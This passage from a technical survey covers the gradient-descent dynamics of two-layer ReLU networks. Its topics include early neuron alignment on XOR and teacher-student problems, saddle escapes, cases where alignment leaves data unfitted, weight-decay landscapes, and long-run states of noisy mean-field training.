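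In *Random Feature Amplification*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023) study four tight clusters centred at ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, scaled to length 1. They fix the output weights, half positive and half negative, and train the weight vectors from small random values. In d dimensions, a random weight vector has a cosine of only about 1/√d with any given centre. But the clusters are so tight that a neuron leaning even this slightly towards μ₁ is on at a clearly larger share of the points around μ₁ than around −μ₁. Points in these two clusters have the same label and pull the neuron in opposite directions, so the surplus around μ₁ gives D a component along μ₁ whose size does not shrink with d.

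The step size is large compared with the starting weights, so the first step of gradient descent almost replaces the old weight vector and raises the cosine from order 1/√d to a constant. The neuron is then on at every training point in its own cluster and off at every point in the opposite one. Over the next steps, its component along μ₁ keeps growing, while its component along μ₂ stays bounded. Both facts are necessary. If the positive neurons pointed along ±(μ₁ + 100μ₂), they would still separate the clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁, but they would respond far more strongly to the negative clusters.

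The proof also holds when an adversary flips a small constant fraction of the labels. If training stops early, after a fixed number of steps, the network assigns every training point its original label, even where the adversary changed it. In simulations with 400 neurons and 15% of labels flipped, the network also fitted the flipped labels when trained for longer. Test accuracy then fell when there were many more training points than dimensions, but not when there were many more dimensions than points.

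A neuron's group depends on two signs. The sign of its output weight determines whether it aligns with ±μ₁ or ±μ₂, and the sign of its initial inner product with that μ determines whether it joins the plus or minus group. If both signs are random, each group receives a quarter of the neurons on average. The chance that m neurons leave some group empty is at most 4(3/4)^m, which is about 1 in 25,000 for 40 neurons. Four neurons are enough to represent the classifier, but they cover all four groups only 9% of the time. Extra neurons add no new directions, but they make it more likely that every group has at least one neuron.

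The same reasoning applies to more than four groups. If each neuron were assigned at random to one of 25 clusters, about 190 neurons would cover them all with 99% probability. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained 4,096 ReLU neurons on 25 clusters in 60 dimensions, with the label depending on a different direction in each cluster. About 16% of the active neurons (some 610) ended within 26° of the plane spanned by a single cluster's centre and its predictive direction. Essentially no random directions came that close. Most active neurons did not specialise this clearly, so not every clustered problem produces the clean division in the XOR proofs.

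### When the irrelevant coordinates dominate

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studies a harder version in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 at random. The two relevant coordinates form a vector of length √2 and the other d − 2 form one of length √(d − 2), so the irrelevant coordinates almost always determine whether a neuron is on.

Each input can be written as z + ξ, where z contains the two relevant coordinates and ξ the rest, and paired with −z + ξ, which has the same label. If |w·ξ| is larger than |w·z|, the neuron is on at both inputs or off at both, and their effects on the relevant coordinates of w cancel. The effects don't cancel for the remaining pairs, which make up a fraction of about √(2/π)·|w·z|/|w|. The relevant coordinates of w therefore change at a rate proportional to the component w already has there. For a positive output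 weight with |a| = |w|, the component along μ₁ grows like exp(0.4t) and the component along μ₂ shrinks at the same rate.

A neuron exactly perpendicular to both μ₁ and μ₂ would not be pulled in any direction. A random start in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to both, so it is close to a saddle point. Growing by a factor of √d at this rate takes about 8 units of time for d = 600 and 14 for d = 60,000. The logarithm of d in Glasgow's training time comes from this slow departure from the saddle point.

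The theorem covers ordinary minibatch SGD on both layers, with new examples at every step. The loss approaches zero as d grows, and the total number of examples is of order d times a power of log d. A network in the lazy regime needs order d² examples. Each batch must contain more than d examples, and Glasgow leaves the case of one example per step open.

### Keeping the four groups balanced

After Glasgow's first phase, at least a tenth of all neurons point strongly in each of the four directions. An even division would put a quarter in each, so the groups may still be quite unequal. The logistic loss corrects this imbalance because each group grows at a rate proportional to the remaining error at its own points. The weakest group has the largest error, so it grows fastest.

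Training both layers helps too. As a neuron's weight vector grows in a useful direction, its output weight also grows, which makes the weight vector grow faster. Neurons without a useful direction lack this feedback, so the gap between them and the others widens exponentially. With fixed output weights, growth would be only linear, and Glasgow's argument would not rule out that the unhelpful neurons eventually contribute a substantial part of the output.

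The balancing argument does not carry over directly to Gaussian inputs, where many points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. Glasgow points out that if the groups became very unequal in this setting, neurons might grow in the wrong direction. In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) avoid this problem by showing that the groups are nearly equal before neurons begin to interact.

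Individual neurons grow at different rates in this setting, so Braun and Imaizumi compare averages over four blocks of neurons, one for each direction. Their argument uses symmetry. Rotating the first two coordinates by 90° turns μ₂ into μ₁ or −μ₁ and reverses every label. If the output weights change sign as well, the equations of the early phase stay the same. The random neurons in one block therefore have the same distribution as those in another, apart from a rotation, and their average contributions differ only through sampling noise, which larger batches reduce.

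The four blocks then grow together, but more and more slowly. Once the average contribution N of a block is large, its relative growth rate falls like 1/N³, because most of the remaining error comes from points near the boundary. The final bound on the loss is of order 1/√(log log d). Without its constant, the bound is 0.62 for a million dimensions and still 0.43 for 10¹⁰⁰, so it gives little information about any real network's loss. A more useful result is that the trained network correctly classifies any point at least a fixed distance from the boundary, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows.

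In a run with 400 neurons in 600 dimensions, the weight vectors gathered around the four directions and the blocks grew at similar rates. The symmetry also matters in practice. When the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, the network still learned the boundary, but its neurons' movement was less orderly. Flipping only 5% of the labels noticeably worsened the predictions on new data.

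### Two neurons that merge and then separate

In XOR data, a neuron stays in the group it joins early in training. Neurons do not always do this when another network, called the teacher, generates the labels for the network being trained, called the student. A teacher with several neurons has several true directions, and the student fits the teacher exactly only by reproducing them.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* analyses the smallest such case. The teacher computes max(0, v₁·x) + max(0, v₂·x), where v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. The student also has two neurons, with both output weights fixed at 1. Gradient flow minimises the average loss over the whole Gaussian input distribution rather than over a finite training set, so there are no activation cones.

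In the early phase, both neurons turn in directions that increase the alignment function G. For angles of up to about 127.5° between the teacher's neurons v₁ and v₂, G is largest along their bisector, the direction halfway between them. In the earlier example with two data points, neurons formed separate groups once the angle exceeded 90°. Gaussian inputs favour merging over a wider range of angles because they lie in all directions, including between the teacher's neurons. Adding neurons to the student would not prevent merging, since the bisector is the best direction for every neuron.

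**Growing to a saddle point.** Once both neurons point along the bisector, their lengths r₁ and r₂ follow

dr₁/dt = dr₂/dt = r_s − ½(r₁ + r₂)

where r_s depends on the teacher's angle. The sum approaches 2r_s, and the difference between the lengths stays constant. With small starting weights of similar size, each neuron therefore ends up with length close to r_s. For a teacher with orthogonal neurons, r_s is about 0.755. The student is then the best possible network with a single direction, and the loss has dropped to 13% of its starting value.

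**Separating.** At this point the gradient is zero, but the point is unstable. Moving both neurons to the same side of the bisector raises the loss, whereas moving them to opposite sides lowers it. Consider an input near their common boundary. After the neurons separate, one can be on there while the other is off. The teacher has such regions too, and a merged pair can't reproduce them. Near the saddle, a small separation in the plane of v₁ and v₂ grows like exp(μt), with

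μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr_s)

where α is the angle between v₁ and v₂. At 90°, μ is about 0.6, so the separation doubles every 1.2 units of time until one neuron approaches v₁ and the other v₂.

The early phase alone cannot produce this outcome, because G omits the interaction between the student's neurons. This interaction matters only once their combined output is large enough to fit most of the target. Therefore, even if the effective width is one after early alignment, it may not be one at the end.

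### What starts the separation, and how long it takes

Two identical neurons would stay at the saddle forever. Their gradients depend only on their own weights and on the common error, so w₁ − w₂ remains zero. Random batches would not separate them, since both neurons are trained on the same batch. Different lengths are not enough either, because if both neurons start exactly on the bisector, the symmetry between v₁ and v₂ keeps them there.

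A similar obstacle occurs in networks that reuse the same weights at different positions of the input. In the setting of *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026), training stays on a plateau if it starts exactly symmetric. An initial asymmetry of order 1/√D, where D is the dimension, lets it escape in a time of order log D.

For the two-neuron student, the important quantity is the initial difference across the bisector, a_init, which is the length of the component of w₁ − w₂ along v₁ − v₂. If r_init is the average starting length of the two neurons, the time until they have separated by a fixed small amount is

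T = (1/μ) ln(1/a_init) − ln(1/r_init)

up to a bounded error. Halving a_init delays the separation by about 1.2 units of time for orthogonal teacher neurons. The second term is there because, for the same a_init, shorter weight vectors are further apart in angle. The theorem requires that

- r_init be smaller than about 1/√d, with additional logarithmic factors;
- the two neurons have similar starting lengths;
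- a_init be at least of order r_init/√d, the typical size of one random coordinate;
- both neurons start on the teacher's side, with positive components along the bisector, and on opposite sides of it in the plane of v₁ and v₂.

Requiring small starting weights helps keep the neurons from separating in the wrong plane. Random starting weights differ far more across the d − 2 directions perpendicular to both v₁ and v₂, taken together, than along v₁ − v₂. But near the saddle, differences along v₁ − v₂ grow twice as fast. Smaller starting weights delay the escape from the saddle, which gives these differences more time to overtake the others.

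Random Gaussian weights satisfy the sign conditions with probability one in eight. A weaker theorem, with no time bound, covers the rest. It shows that from almost every start of any size, gradient flow ends with one student neuron at v₁ and the other at v₂. The proof relies on a complete classification of the points where the gradient is zero. Each such point with both student neurons nonzero is either a perfect fit or a saddle with a downhill direction. In simulations from random starts, the time to separation grew by about ½ ln d, as the formula predicts, and the rest of training took about the same time in every dimension.

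### Saddles that do not push neurons apart

The downhill direction at the saddle is essential, as a linear target shows. In *When Both Layers Learn*, the neuron with a positive output sign turns towards the target vector β and the one with a negative sign turns towards −β, so they never merge. By the end of training, their contributions add up to max(0, β·x) − max(0, −β·x), which equals β·x. The theorem holds with high probability once the number of examples n exceeds a constant times d, even though gradient descent reuses the same examples at every step.

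*When Both Layers Learn* also identifies a continuous family of bad stationary points, where both neurons point along β, or both along −β. Their outputs partly cancel, and the network fits the target on half of the inputs and outputs zero on the other half. These points are saddles with no direction of negative curvature, so small differences between the neurons don't grow exponentially there. In one run, two neurons that started near 1.5β got stuck at such a point. With small starting weights, the neurons avoid this outcome because they move in opposite directions from the beginning.

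Two ReLU neurons can fit the linear target β·x only if their output signs differ. When the signs were chosen at random, training got stuck whenever they agreed, which happens half the time. A wider network rarely has this problem, but its neurons need not recover β individually. In a run with four neurons, none ended along β or −β, though the weight vectors in the two sign groups added up to exactly these vectors. Several such solutions exist because two neurons with opposite input weights and opposite output weights together compute a linear function, and only the sum of these pairs has to equal β·x.

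### Recovering more than two teacher neurons

Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, consider k orthogonal teacher neurons of equal length and a student network with m neurons, where m may be larger than k. They prove that each student neuron aligns with its nearest teacher neuron, that student neurons sharing a teacher neuron grow to similar lengths, and that the loss then falls at least as fast as 1/T³ after T further steps.

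The theorem relies heavily on two assumptions about the initial weights. Every student neuron must start at an angle clearly below 90° to one teacher neuron and be almost perpendicular to all the others. Each teacher neuron must also be the nearest one for between a third and three times an equal share of the m student neurons. Random weights in high dimension usually fail the first condition, because their cosines with all the teacher neurons are of order 1/√d and none stands out. So the theorem covers training only after the symmetry between the teacher neurons has been broken.

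A simple example also casts doubt on the claim that student neurons align with single teacher neurons while they are still tiny. If the teacher neurons v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal and of length 1, and a tiny student points exactly along v₁, the gradient formula used by Zhu and colleagues gives the student a velocity of 0.66v₁ + 0.25v₂. The second term turns the student away from v₁ and towards the bisector, as in the two-neuron analysis. The alignment step therefore appears to need a repair or a further condition.

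The experiments are better evidence for where the neurons end up than for how they get there. Zhu and colleagues trained 12 to 40 student neurons to fit two or four teacher neurons in 100 dimensions. The students approached the teacher's directions, but the researchers acknowledge that the transition from alignment to growth is not very clear in these runs.

When the teacher and student are both very wide, the student's neurons may take much longer to separate. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies networks whose width k grows in proportion to the input dimension. It builds on Saad and Solla (1995), who attributed long plateaus in narrow networks to an unstable point where every student neuron overlaps equally with every teacher neuron.

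In the wide case, the student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target collectively, while its overlaps with individual teacher neurons remain of order 1/√d. A substantial share of the neurons specialises only after a time of order k^r/(log k)^(r−2), where r is the lowest degree above two in the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian inputs. For ReLU, r is 4, so doubling the width makes this time nearly sixteen times as long. With two neurons, specialisation took only a time of order log d. The wide-case estimate comes from statistical physics and assumes that averages over many neurons behave predictably, so it is less certain than the two-neuron theorem.

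### Alignment at the end of training

Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, prove that neurons can also align with the teacher's directions late in training, when the loss is already small. Their teacher has a fixed number of neurons with positive or negative output weights. The neurons' weight vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and no two are parallel or opposite. The student also has a trainable linear term.

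Their algorithm differs from ordinary training. It first subtracts the constant and linear parts from the labels. In the two-neuron problem, the linear part pulls both neurons to the bisector, so removing it keeps them from merging. One large gradient step then moves the student's neurons into the teacher's subspace. If the student is wide enough, its neurons cover this subspace so densely that every teacher neuron has a student neuron nearby. The algorithm next adjusts only the neurons' sizes, which is a convex problem, and finally trains both layers, halving the weight decay each round.

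The proof for the last stage groups the student neurons by their nearest teacher neuron. It shows that the loss can still fall if nearby student neurons move towards their teacher and distant ones shrink towards zero. Weight decay is important because two student neurons with similar directions and opposite output signs can cancel each other, and fitting the data alone would not make them shrink. Weight decay also balances |a| and |w| in each neuron, so the total penalty becomes proportional to Σ|a||w| and favours a few well-placed directions.

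In the limit, every student neuron either vanishes or lies exactly on the line through a teacher neuron. It may point the opposite way, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by z, which the linear term can account for. Most earlier proofs about the first few gradient steps show only that the student learns the teacher's subspace, which is a less precise result. With continued training, the required width depends only on the teacher, whereas if the weight vectors stayed fixed after those first steps, the student would need more and more neurons to reach a smaller error.

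Zhou and Ge use the convex step to get from the early phase to the region where their final argument applies. They leave open whether training both layers together would reach that region without this step.

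## When early alignment leaves the data unfitted

In most of the proofs so far, training ends with a network that fits its data. Early alignment can prevent this, because once all the neurons point in the same direction, none are left in other directions to correct the remaining errors. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens with only three data points, even in an infinitely wide network.

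### Three points that form a V

The theorem covers data sets with three inputs near −1, 0 and 1 on a line and labels near 1, 0 and 1. Each coordinate and label can vary by up to about 1/6, but the middle label must be positive, and the outer inputs must lie between −1 and 1, just inside those endpoints.

Two neurons can exactly fit the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. One has its boundary near −0.047 and rises to the right, and the other has its boundary near 0.047 and rises to the left. Gradient flow from a small initialisation doesn't find this solution.

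With the constant coordinate, the data points are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1). All angles between them are acute and all labels are positive, so every live neuron with a positive output weight becomes active at all three points. This takes at most 1.9 units of time if |a| = |w|. These neurons then align with the only extremal vector, the label-weighted sum of the points, (0, 2.1). Neurons with negative output weights shrink. About 27% of all directions are dead.

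The merged group points along (0, 1), so it computes a constant s. As it grows, its D is (0, 2.1 − 3s), which reaches zero at s = 0.7, the average label. The network's output is then the least-squares line, which is flat for these data. The errors at the three points are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, and the loss, which started at 0.335, stops falling at 0.09.

With less symmetric data, the group also turns while it grows, and the proof has to show that it stays active at every data point. Boursier and Flammarion trained a network of 200,000 neurons for 2 million steps of gradient descent on the inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The least-squares direction for these data is about 16° from the extremal vector. At the end of training, every neuron was active at all three points or at none, and the network computed the least-squares line.

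### Why more neurons and more time do not help

Once the network computes the flat line, the errors take the place of the labels in the alignment function:

G(w) = 0.3 max(0, w·x₁) − 0.6 max(0, w·x₂) + 0.3 max(0, w·x₃)

G is zero for a neuron that is on at all three points, because the errors of a least-squares fit cancel in this sum. G is positive for a neuron that is on at only one of the outer points, whether or not it is also on at the middle one. A neuron of this second kind with a positive output weight would grow and lower the loss, and the two-neuron solution consists of such neurons. But early alignment has moved them all into the cone where neurons are on at all three points.

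Neurons with negative output weights may remain in those cones. Since G is positive there, their growth would increase the loss, so training shrinks them.

Adding neurons before training only makes the merged group larger. This holds even in the mean-field limit, because the threshold for the starting scale doesn't depend on the width. Training longer doesn't help either, because the network converges to a point where the gradient is zero.

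The starting weights determine whether this point is a saddle or a local minimum. If |a| = |w|, some neurons may shrink to zero. The point is then a saddle, because regrowing such a neuron in a suitable direction would lower the loss. If |a| > |w|, no output weight can reach zero, and the point is a local minimum.

### The conflict with global-convergence theorems

Two earlier theorems seem to rule out such a failure in infinitely wide networks. In the mean-field limit, the loss is a convex function of the distribution of neurons. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves that if gradient flow on this distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum. The proof assumes that each neuron's output is differentiable in its weights and that the starting neurons are spread widely enough. For the networks in this section,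 the second assumption means that the starting neurons cover every direction with both signs of the output weight.

In terms of G, their argument is that a·G(w) is positive for some a and w whenever the network is not at a global minimum. If neurons still cover every direction, some are close to that choice of a and w, and they grow exponentially until the network moves away.

The neurons must therefore keep covering every direction during training. With a smooth activation function, neighbouring neurons move at similar velocities, so training can crowd them together or spread them thinly, but it can't open a gap between them in finite time.

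With ReLU and finitely many data points, a gap can open between neurons that start close together. In the three-point example, consider a neuron that is barely on at the input 0.9 and off at the other two. It turns away from the edge of its cone at a speed that doesn't depend on how close to the edge it started. A neuron just across the edge is off at all three inputs and doesn't move. This opens a gap between the two that no other neuron fills.

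*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) extends the theory to ReLU by assuming smoothly distributed data instead. If the inputs have a suitable density, a small turn switches a neuron on or off for only a small share of the data, so D varies smoothly with direction even though the ReLU has a kink. A finite training set violates this assumption, since even a tiny turn can switch a neuron on or off at an entire data point.

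Wojtowytsch's starting weights satisfy |a| ≤ |w|, whereas Boursier and Flammarion require |a| ≥ |w|. Weights with |a| = |w| satisfy both conditions, so the starting weights don't explain the different outcomes.

Both global-convergence theorems are also conditional. Chizat and Bach assume that the flow converges, and they give no width at which a finite network behaves like the limit. Wojtowytsch proves that the loss reaches its lowest possible value exactly when a·G, computed from the current errors, converges to a single limit. The theorem requires a further technical condition, which holds for two-dimensional inputs but can fail in eight or more dimensions. In the three-point example, a·G converges to a nonzero function, and the loss stays above its minimum.

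Small changes to the setting can prevent the failure. If some neurons start with |w| > |a|, their output weights may change sign during early alignment, which supplies the missing neurons. Boursier and Flammarion report that the three-point network then reaches a global minimum. Leaky ReLU also helps in a very wide network, because no neuron is dead. Some neurons start almost opposite to D and turn very slowly, so at any time a few are still passing through the useful cones. For a fixed width, however, a small enough initialisation still leads to the failure. Boursier and Flammarion expect that both remedies can fail on other data, and they leave open whether the same failure occurs in classification.

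### When leaving the data unfitted improves predictions

A network that can't fit its training data also can't fit the noise in them. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion study labels of the form

y = β·x + noise

where x and −x are equally likely, the inputs vary by similar amounts in all directions, and no input is nearly perpendicular to β. Each neuron starts with |a| ≥ 2|w|. Suppose the starting scale is below a threshold of order 1/d and the number of training points n exceeds one of order d³ log d. Then a network of any width converges, with probability at least 1 − O(d²/n + 2^(−m)) for m neurons, to

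f(x) = max(0, β₊·x) − max(0, −β₋·x)

Here β₊ is the least-squares fit to the training points with β·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the least-squares fit to the remaining points. With enough data, both are close to β, so the network is nearly linear.

The sample size requirement comes from the early phase. For large n, D is nearly the same for every neuron, with a sampling error of order √(d² log n / n). The proof requires D·x to have the same sign as β·x at every training point, and the margin for this is of order 1/√d relative to the length of x. The sampling error falls below that margin once n is of order d³ log d.

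Neurons with positive output weights are then active on exactly the training points where β·x ≥ 0, and those with negative output weights are active on the rest. No training point activates both groups, so each group fits its own linear regression. A regression with d coefficients generally can't match more than d noisy labels, so the training loss stays positive.

The test error, by contrast, approaches the minimum set by the unavoidable noise. The excess is of order d/n, so it vanishes as the number of samples n grows. When a network fits noisy labels exactly in a fixed dimension, the excess doesn't vanish, and in some cases it grows with n.

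The authors call the sample size at which a network stops fitting its data the optimisation threshold. They looked for it by training 10,000 neurons with SGD in five dimensions, for 8 million steps, with noise of variance 0.09. They used Gaussian inputs and starting weights, which don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

| | 500 training points | 5,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the training labels | yes | no |
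| Test loss | much higher than least squares | slightly higher than least squares |
| Neurons within about 26° of the least-squares line through the origin | 31% | 91% |

The threshold was about 3,000 points. Above it, a few unaligned neurons still grew and fitted some of the noise, so the training loss was slightly lower than that of least squares.

In ten dimensions, the network stopped fitting the data at around 10,000 points and came close to the least-squares solution only at around 80,000. The authors consider the first number roughly consistent with growth like d³. But cubic growth would have multiplied this threshold by eight when d doubled, and it rose only about threefold. The number of points at which the network came close to least squares rose by much more than eightfold. Two values of d are too few to establish a growth rate.

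Dan Qiao and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2024, arguing that for one-dimensional inputs and large samples, gradient descent with large steps can't settle at a network that fits noisy data. To test whether this explained their own result, Boursier and Flammarion continued a run with 8,000 points while reducing the step size from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss fell only from 0.082 to just above 0.0815, so large steps were not what kept the network from fitting the data in this run. Shrinking the steps also limits how far the weights can move, but a separate run from scratch with steps of 0.001 again ended near the least-squares solution.

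They also replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models. Chizat and Bach's theory predicts that an infinitely wide GELU network should fit the data if training converges. A GELU network with 10,000 neurons did not fit the data, even at 500 points. They suggest this is because GELU is close to linear near zero, where the neurons start. Training with the Adam optimiser gave similar results. A smooth activation therefore restores the guarantee for infinitely wide networks, but a network of ordinary size may be far from that limit.

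### Weight decay and the loss landscape

Weight decay changes which networks are global minima, because many networks may fit the data but few do so with the smallest weights. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier and colleagues ask how wide a network must be before bad local minima become rare. At a bad local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although a lower loss exists elsewhere.

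They divide the possible weight settings into regions. Within a region, each neuron has a fixed activation pattern and a fixed sign of its output weight. If the width exceeds a bound of order

min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) · log(n/ε)

then all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum and no bad local minimum. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay*, an earlier version of the paper, described such a landscape as "free of spurious local minima". The revised wording is weaker, and it matches the theorem, which allows exceptions.

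The proof starts from the fact that some optimal network has at most n + 1 active neurons. A region is good if it includes neurons with all the patterns and signs that this network uses. With enough neurons, a random region almost certainly does. The number of combinations of pattern and sign is

4 · Σ C(n − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

This number is 12 for three points in the plane (six cones times two signs) and 65,536 for 16 points in eight dimensions. In experiments with up to 16 points, nearly all regions contained a global minimum once the width exceeded this number. At smaller widths, few regions did, but at most about a tenth contained a bad local minimum.

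Karhadkar and colleagues showed in 2024 that, without weight decay, a width of order n/d is enough to make regions with bad stationary points rare. But training can still reach them. In the three-point example, early alignment moves the network into a region where every neuron with a positive output weight is active at all the points or at none, and the network gets stuck there. Such regions make up a fraction (2/3)^m of the total, which is less than one in 10¹⁷ for m = 100 neurons.

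Boursier and colleagues prove a similar result with weight decay. They take d unit-length inputs near certain fixed directions in d ≥ 3 dimensions, with labels from a single neuron. If the initialisation is small enough and the weight decay weak enough, all the neurons that stay active end up pointing in the same direction. The network fits the labels almost exactly, but it isn't a global minimum of the penalised loss because a network with two directions could fit them with smaller weights, as in the data sets that Chistikov and colleagues found. This holds for any width m ≥ 2, with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m.

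The neurons merge before weak weight decay has much effect. Weight decay could later favour a second direction, but no active neuron is left to align with it. The endpoint is usually a saddle rather than a local minimum, since some neurons have shrunk to zero and could in principle grow again.

This failure can make only a small difference. With three inputs exactly at the paper's reference directions, half the sum of squared weights is 1 for the single neuron and about 0.99 for a two-neuron network that fits the same labels, with its neurons active on different sets of points.

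With large starting weights, the network first fits the data in the lazy regime, and weight decay then slowly rearranges the neurons. Boursier and colleagues think their count of regions is informative in this case, though they don't prove it. In a run with 100 neurons in five dimensions, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 passes through it, but its weight vectors began to concentrate in fewer directions only after about 10 million. With small starting weights, this happened in under 1,000 passes, and the network ended up with fewer directions but larger total weights.

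### Unfitted noise and unfitted signal

Whether alignment helps or harms predictions depends on what the network leaves unfitted. In the linear model, the unfitted part is noise, so even a perfect predictor would miss the training labels. The three-point theorem does not separate pattern from noise. The flat line misses the pattern if the V is real, but it may be the better guess if the low middle label is an error.

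When the target has several features, alignment can help, but only with more data. Boursier and Flammarion repeated their five-dimensional experiment with labels from five ReLU neurons plus noise. The network stopped fitting the training labels once the training set reached around 2,000 points, but its training and test losses did not both come close to the noise level until around 17,000 points. So a network that no longer fits its training data may still be far from the best predictor.

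In another experiment, Boursier and Flammarion trained a wide network on 40 points on a line, with noise-free labels from a network of eight neurons. They drew a and w independently, so some neurons started with |w| > |a|, and neurons still pointed in all directions when the first ones began to grow. After that first growth, several cones were empty. The final network was equivalent to one with five neurons and missed part of the signal, two small bumps in the target. Each bump affected only a few training points, so only neurons in a few narrow cones could have fitted it, and those cones were empty.

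The paper suggests an intermediate starting scale as a practical compromise, large enough for the network to fit the data and small enough for neurons to learn useful directions. Such scales are harder to analyse than either extreme, and the paper's theorems do not cover them.

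## Very wide networks trained with noise and weight decay

In the three-point example, training got stuck because early alignment had left no neurons in the cones where new ones were needed. If training adds a little random noise to the weights at every step, some neurons keep reaching every cone. Together with weight decay, the noise gives an infinitely wide network a single long-run state that doesn't depend on its starting weights. As the noise tends to zero, that state becomes simple enough to describe for almost any training data.

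### A unique long-run state

Noisy SGD adds Gaussian noise to ordinary SGD with weight decay. For a neuron with weights θ = (a, w) and a randomly chosen example (x, y), the step is

θ ← θ + 2s(y − f(x))·∇[a max(0, w·x)] − 2sλθ + √(2sT)·g

where s is the step size and g is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. In this section λ is the strength of weight decay, not the starting scale. The temperature T sets the strength of the noise.

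The network's output is the average of its neurons' outputs. In the mean-field limit, training moves the distribution ρ of neurons so as to lower the free energy

F(ρ) = ½ (mean squared error) + ½λ (mean of a² + |w|²) − T (entropy of ρ)

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. The first two terms are convex in ρ, and the entropy term makes F strictly convex. Mei and colleagues proved in 2018 that F has exactly one minimiser and that training converges to it. The starting distribution needs only a density, finite entropy and thin tails, so the initial weights don't have to be small.

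Their theorem assumes that each neuron's output is smooth and bounded, which is false for ReLU neurons. The results below therefore start from neurons with a rounded kink and a cap on their weights and outputs. The rounding then goes to zero and the cap goes to infinity, growing at least exponentially in 1/T.

### One input: at most three kinks in each gap

In *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021) studied networks with one input and a bias. At any positive temperature, the function computed in the long-run state is smooth. As the temperature goes to zero, it approaches a piecewise linear function with at most three kinks between neighbouring training inputs, counting kinks at the inputs themselves. If there are three, one is at each input and the third is strictly between them.

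The number of kinks depends on the number of training points, however wide the network is. This is a strong restriction, because a ReLU network with a thousand neurons can have a thousand kinks.

The proof uses the curvature of the function. A ReLU neuron is linear everywhere except at its boundary, so the curvature at an input x comes only from neurons whose boundary is at x. Shevchenko and colleagues show that these neurons contribute almost no curvature except near at most three places in each gap. Elsewhere, for fixed weight decay, the curvature falls in proportion to T. The weight decay λ may also tend to zero, provided it does so slowly enough that λ^(7/4)/T goes to infinity.

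This result is about the function the network computes and does not establish how the individual neurons behave. In principle, a network could compute a function with few kinks while its weight vectors pointed in all directions, for example if most output weights were zero.

### Several inputs: at most 2P − 1 directions

Liang and colleagues extended the theorem to any number of inputs in July 2026. Let P be the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups, counting the split that leaves one group empty. Each split corresponds to two activation cones, since either group can be the one where the neuron is on, so there are 2P cones. They also showed that, as the noise vanishes, the neurons lie on at most 2P − 1 directions.

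For n points in general position in d dimensions, a formula that Cover published in 1965 gives

P = Σ C(n − 1, i), summed over i from 0 to d

For three points in the plane that are not on one line, P = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, because a line can leave all three on one side or separate any one of them from the other two. The bound is then seven directions. For ten points in the plane, P = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 and the bound is 91.

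The bound on the effective width doesn't depend on the network's actual width, but it can be enormous. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions it is about 5 × 10²³, far more than the number of neurons in any real network. Liang and colleagues don't know whether the bound is tight, and their experiments suggest that it can be improved.

### From the long-run state to one quadratic per cone

The minimiser of the free energy satisfies

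ρ(a, w) ∝ exp([a·G(w) − ½λ(a² + |w|²)]/T), where G(w) = (1/n) Σ_k (y_k − f(x_k)) max(0, w·x_k)

G is the alignment function with the network's remaining errors in place of the labels. Those errors depend on the network f, which ρ defines, so the equation is a self-consistency condition on ρ. Nobody can write down ρ explicitly for general data, but the form of the equation restricts where neurons can be.

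Within one activation cone, G(w) = w·D for a fixed vector D. Completing the square in a turns the expression in square brackets into

−½λ(a − w·D/λ)² − ½λQ(w), with Q(w) = |w|² − (w·D)²/λ²

This is the quadratic function for that cone. For a weight vector of length r and direction u, it equals r²(1 − G(u)²/λ²), so its sign depends on how |G(u)| compares with λ.

- If |G(u)| is less than λ, Q grows with the length of the neuron. Long neurons are then exponentially unlikely, and the typical length shrinks to zero with the noise.
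- If |G(u)| is greater than λ, the density increases with length without limit, so the total probability could not be 1. With capped neurons the total stays finite, but it would exceed an upper bound that the proof establishes separately. The set of such directions therefore shrinks to nothing as the cap grows.
- If |G(u)| equals λ, fitting the errors and weight decay balance exactly, and neurons of any length can remain.

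In the limit, |G(u)| is at most λ in every direction, and only neurons in directions where |G(u)| equals λ still contribute to the function. The squared term forces a to equal w·D/λ, so |a| = |w|, and all neurons that point in the same direction have output weights of the same sign.

### Why a cone can hold only one direction

Each cone contains at most one direction with G = λ. If there were two, the direction halfway between them would also be in the cone, because the cone is convex. The average of the two unit vectors also has w·D = λ, but it is shorter than 1, so rescaling it to length 1 would raise w·D above λ. For two directions 60° apart, G at the halfway direction would be λ/cos 30°, or about 1.15λ. This is impossible because G can't exceed λ. By the same argument, each cone contains at most one direction with G = −λ.

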